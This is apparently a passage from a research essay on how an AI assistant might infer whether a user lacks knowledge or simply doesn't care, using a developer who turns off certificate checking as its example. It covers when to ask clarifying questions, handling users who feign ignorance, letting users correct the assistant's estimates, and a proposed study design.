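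People's behaviour after an explanation is better evidence about their values. Suppose the assistant explains the risk to the developer with the 30% estimate, and that the explanation works for nine in ten people who did not know about the risk. If the developer still leaves the check off, the chance that they are indifferent rises from 25% to 64%. If they switch it back on, that chance falls to 13%. Without the explanation, the same behaviour would have left it at 25%.

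This relies on people deciding for themselves. Volunteers in the Lumière studies took the hidden experts' suggestions seriously even when the experts had guessed wrong. Similarly, a developer might switch the check back on just to please the assistant. It would help if the assistant described what the setting does and let the developer choose, but it shouldn't withhold good advice to avoid influencing that choice.

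### Work that nobody marks

Skill is hard to estimate from most work, such as a deployment script or a business plan, because there is no right answer to compare it with and nobody marks it. Tutors could trace knowledge because they marked every step.

The joint update can work without marks if a language model judges how likely an action would be under each explanation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this for goals. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The method uses these verbal scores instead of the probabilities a model assigns to text, because those probabilities often shift with irrelevant features such as typos or length. Such shifts matter even more when estimating skill, because a typo could make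 an expert look like a beginner.

Such judgments will often be wrong, but some errors matter more than others. If people without the knowledge would actually disable the check 35% of the time instead of 70%, the probable beginner's chance of indifference rises only from 25% to 29%. The probable expert's chance of indifference depends most on how often careful experts disable checks. Raising that rate from 5% to 20% lowers the chance from 57% to 38%. An assistant should therefore be slowest to draw conclusions about the values of people it considers skilled.

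Software can also check parts of an open-ended task. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* reports an experiment in which almost half the participants wrongly believed they had created a valid self-signed certificate. A program can test the certificate in a moment, and the result is better evidence than the person's report.

There may be no such test for a business plan, in which case the skill estimate would be little more than a language model's impression of the writing. That impression can be misleading, as it was with Siyan and colleagues' novices, who copied their exam questions. The assistant should therefore keep the estimate close to its starting point and rely more on asking the user.

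### When to ask

People usually know what they want from a task better than they know the gaps in their own knowledge. This suggests that an assistant could ask users about their goals and test their skill. *Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (2026) proposes combining students' written reflections with their test records, because students misjudge what they know. The reflections leave out many of the concepts on the test, so the method has to infer what students believe about those concepts.

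The wording of the question also matters. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Do you care about security?", so the assistant would learn almost nothing from the answer. "Is this a test server?" separates the explanations better and is easier to answer honestly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, deducts four of ten points when a model's questions miss the most important unknown.

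Even a good question takes the user time to read and answer. REVOIR estimates how much an answer would improve the assistant's next action, and the assistant asks only if the improvement is worth that time.

In the certificate case, suppose leaving the check off causes a careful developer a loss of 10 units, and securing the connection wastes 1 unit of an indifferent developer's time. If there is a 25% chance that the developer is indifferent, the expected loss is 7.5 from leaving the check off and 0.25 from securing the connection. Knowing for certain what the developer cares about would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.25, so if asking a question causes a loss of 0.5, the assistant should secure the connection without asking and mention that it has done so.

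Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that this is an embedded device on which the check can never succeed, and that switching the check on would break the product, a loss of 10 units. Finding this out first would avoid an expected loss of about 1 unit, which is enough to justify asking a question. The useful question is about the device rather than the developer's values.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, nearly the same share as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. With examples from other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

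In a question-answering task, REVOIR also asked users less when they could correct it afterwards. Asking less is efficient only if users notice the mistakes, and a beginner may not. The assistant therefore needs its skill estimate to judge how much to rely on corrections. REVOIR does not estimate skill, and its tests used a language model as the user.

Ordinary models seem to ask too few clarifying questions, and in the same experiments they asked even fewer at higher reasoning effort. *EgoUseBench* (2026) shows that success rates can hide this problem. It tested agents that selected items on websites using images from the user's point of view. In 69 of 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request were still plausible, so most of the successes were partly luck. The agent had received an answer that resolved the ambiguity in only three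 of the successful runs.

### Someone who pretends not to know

An assistant that gives beginners the benefit of the doubt gives people a reason to pose as beginners. A developer who understands the setting might say "I have no idea what this does" so that the assistant assumes ignorance and carries on.

A user's claim to lack the knowledge is still evidence, but the assistant should allow for people who would make it falsely. For the developer with a 90% chance of having the knowledge, the edit raised the chance of indifference to 57%. Suppose 80% of people who lack the knowledge would say so, while 25% of indifferent experts and 2% of careful experts would falsely say the same. The claim then lowers the chance of indifference to 46%. If the assistant had fully believed the claim, that chance would have fallen to 20%.

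Pretending not to know also becomes harder to believe each time the assistant explains the risk. If the developer still leaves the check off after one explanation, the chance of indifference rises to 82%, assuming that nine in ten of those who really did not know understood the explanation.

The better protection is to limit what a user can gain by claiming ignorance. If the developer gets only an explanation and a safer alternative, there is little reason to fake it. Problems begin when an assistant treats ignorance as an excuse and does something for a confused user that it would refuse to do for an informed one. People whose passwords are sent over an unencrypted connection face the same risk whether or not the developer understands it, so the decision to help should depend on the harm. Dangerous requests are harder to handle because the explanation itself may be what the user wants.

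Pretending to be an expert may be the more common problem, since a beginner can easily stop the warnings by saying "I know what I'm doing." The simulated users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests answered according to what they really wanted, except in one variant that simulated inattentive users, so those tests provide little evidence about either kind of pretence.

### Letting users see and correct the estimates

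Some people will find it condescending or invasive for an assistant to keep an estimate of what they don't know. Leaving the estimate unwritten doesn't solve the problem, since a language model can form one anyway.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues found such an impression inside an open chat model from Meta. They trained simple classifiers to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the model's internal activity. They showed these readings beside the chat to 19 people, who could change them. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average.

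The chatbot's impression of the user affected its answers. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. One participant found that answers became much shorter when they changed the level of education or class. Five participants described the inferences as uncomfortable. But the group rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and one participant said of a permanent user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." All 19 participants had degrees, so the study provides little evidence about how it feels to have a chatbot rate your education as low.

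Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. The users rated 77% of the inferences accurate and were mostly curious about them, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some of the errors resemble the misattributions in earlier sections. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system mistook a detail from it for a fact about that person. The system also inferred a habit from another person's single request, and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

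Of the 166 accurate inferences, participants did not consider 23 useful for the system to know. They were also much more comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5) than with advertisers using it (2.58). A skill estimate that stays within the assistant and affects only how it helps would probably bother people least, although the study did not ask about skill separately.

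Some tutoring software shows students estimates of their skill. In Kerly, Ellis and Bull's *CALMsystem*, students compared the tutor's view of their knowledge with their own and used a chatbot to negotiate over the differences. Bull argues in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* that these negotiations also keep the estimates accurate by supplying new data. *A New Perspective of Negotiation-Based Dialog to Enhance Metacognitive Skills* reports that a similar system made students significantly better at judging what they knew. Students expect a tutor to assess them, but someone who only wants a deployment fixed may not want to negotiate over an estimate of their skill.

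A short note about the developer would be enough: "March: turned off certificate checking, probably without knowing the risk." It describes one event instead of calling the person a novice, and the developer can correct it in a few words. If they reply that they knew the risk and had no alternative, the assistant should treat that as strong evidence about their goal but weaker evidence about their skill, since people misjudge their own knowledge.

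*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers on creative work with AI, found that systems rarely represent the user's intent in a form the user can inspect and revise, and almost never separate tentative preferences from firm ones.

### Could a capable model do this without a written record?

A strong language model may already weigh whether a user doesn't know something or doesn't care about it, without storing any probabilities. If so, the explicit procedure would add computation and make the assistant less flexible for little benefit.

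Older models did not update well on their own. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had assistants recommend one of three flights to simulated travellers with hidden preferences, then told them which flight the traveller had chosen. An explicit program that applied Bayes' rule improved over five rounds. Google's Gemma 2 9B did not, until the researchers trained it:

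| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained to imitate the Bayesian program | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Imitating the program's educated guesses worked better than learning from the right answers, and what the models learned carried over to hotels and online shopping. Google Research's post about the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, says that models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Assuming that everyone understands their settings would be a similar shortcut. The flight task suited the explicit program, though, because the program had a full list of the 624 kinds of traveller in advance.

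Newer models are much better at the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. Models that reason computed the exact probabilities in a simple version of a made-up protein classification task. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities in a version too complex to solve exactly. A current model could therefore easily do the arithmetic in this section.

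The protein task gave the model a list of possible classes, but an assistant has to think of the right explanations itself, such as that the developer might not know what the setting does. An assistant may also fail to use information it already has. Dey and colleagues found that models kept acting on doubtful stored preferences even though their internal activity reflected whether a preference was still reliable. Prompting did not reliably fix this, but training aimed at the problem helped.

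An explicit record also lasts between conversations, and a user can correct it. Hooshyar and colleagues add that an explicit learner model lets people trace which answers or attempts led to a conclusion. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) suggests that language models adapt poorly to students partly because they don't build an explicit model of each student. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from small or older language models.

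An assistant could also combine the two approaches. A language model could propose the explanations and estimate how likely each action is under them, while a few lines of code do the update and save the result.

### A test of explicit against implicit modelling

A fair comparison would test three versions of the same language model. The first would have an ordinary memory, the second would have the same memory and an instruction to consider what the user knows and wants, and the third would keep the explicit estimates of skill and goals and update them together. All three should get the same conversations and about the same amount of computation, so that gains from extra reasoning are not mistaken for gains from the method.

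The participants should be real developers, because simulated ones would follow whatever theory their designers built in. The researchers would test the developers' knowledge of certificates beforehand and hide the results from the assistant. At the end, the researchers could measure how much the developers care about security by fully explaining the risk and offering a choice between a quick insecure fix and a slower safe one.

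The study would run for several weeks. Halfway through, half of the participants would take a lesson on certificates elsewhere. An assistant that relies on old estimates should then start to misjudge those participants. The researchers would also ask some participants to pretend to be beginners, and give others a device on which the check cannot succeed.

The researchers should compare each version's stated probabilities with people's measured knowledge and values. Scoring only how well each version predicts the next action would not be enough, since a careful beginner and a careless expert both disable the check. The researchers should also count how many people ended up with an insecure connection they did not want, how many explanations and questions were unnecessary, and how often people found the assistant condescending.

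The researchers would also need to confirm that the estimates affect what the assistant does. Adak and colleagues recommend checking this in tutors by changing the estimate of the student and seeing whether the teaching changes. Here the researchers could change only the stored skill estimate. The assistant should then explain more or less, while its estimate of the developer's goals stays the same.

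The versions without a record need a different method, and *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) offers one. The researchers show a model the route a learner takes through a network, and the model chooses one connection to teach the learner. They then check whether the model's choices match those of a teacher who infers what the learner doesn't know or those of a teacher who follows a rule of thumb.

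If the instructed version does as well as the explicit one, even after the lesson and with people who are pretending, the main remaining reason to keep explicit estimates is that users can see and correct them. If the explicit version has more accurate probabilities but leaves just as many developers with connections they did not want, it is probably not worth building for this kind of task.
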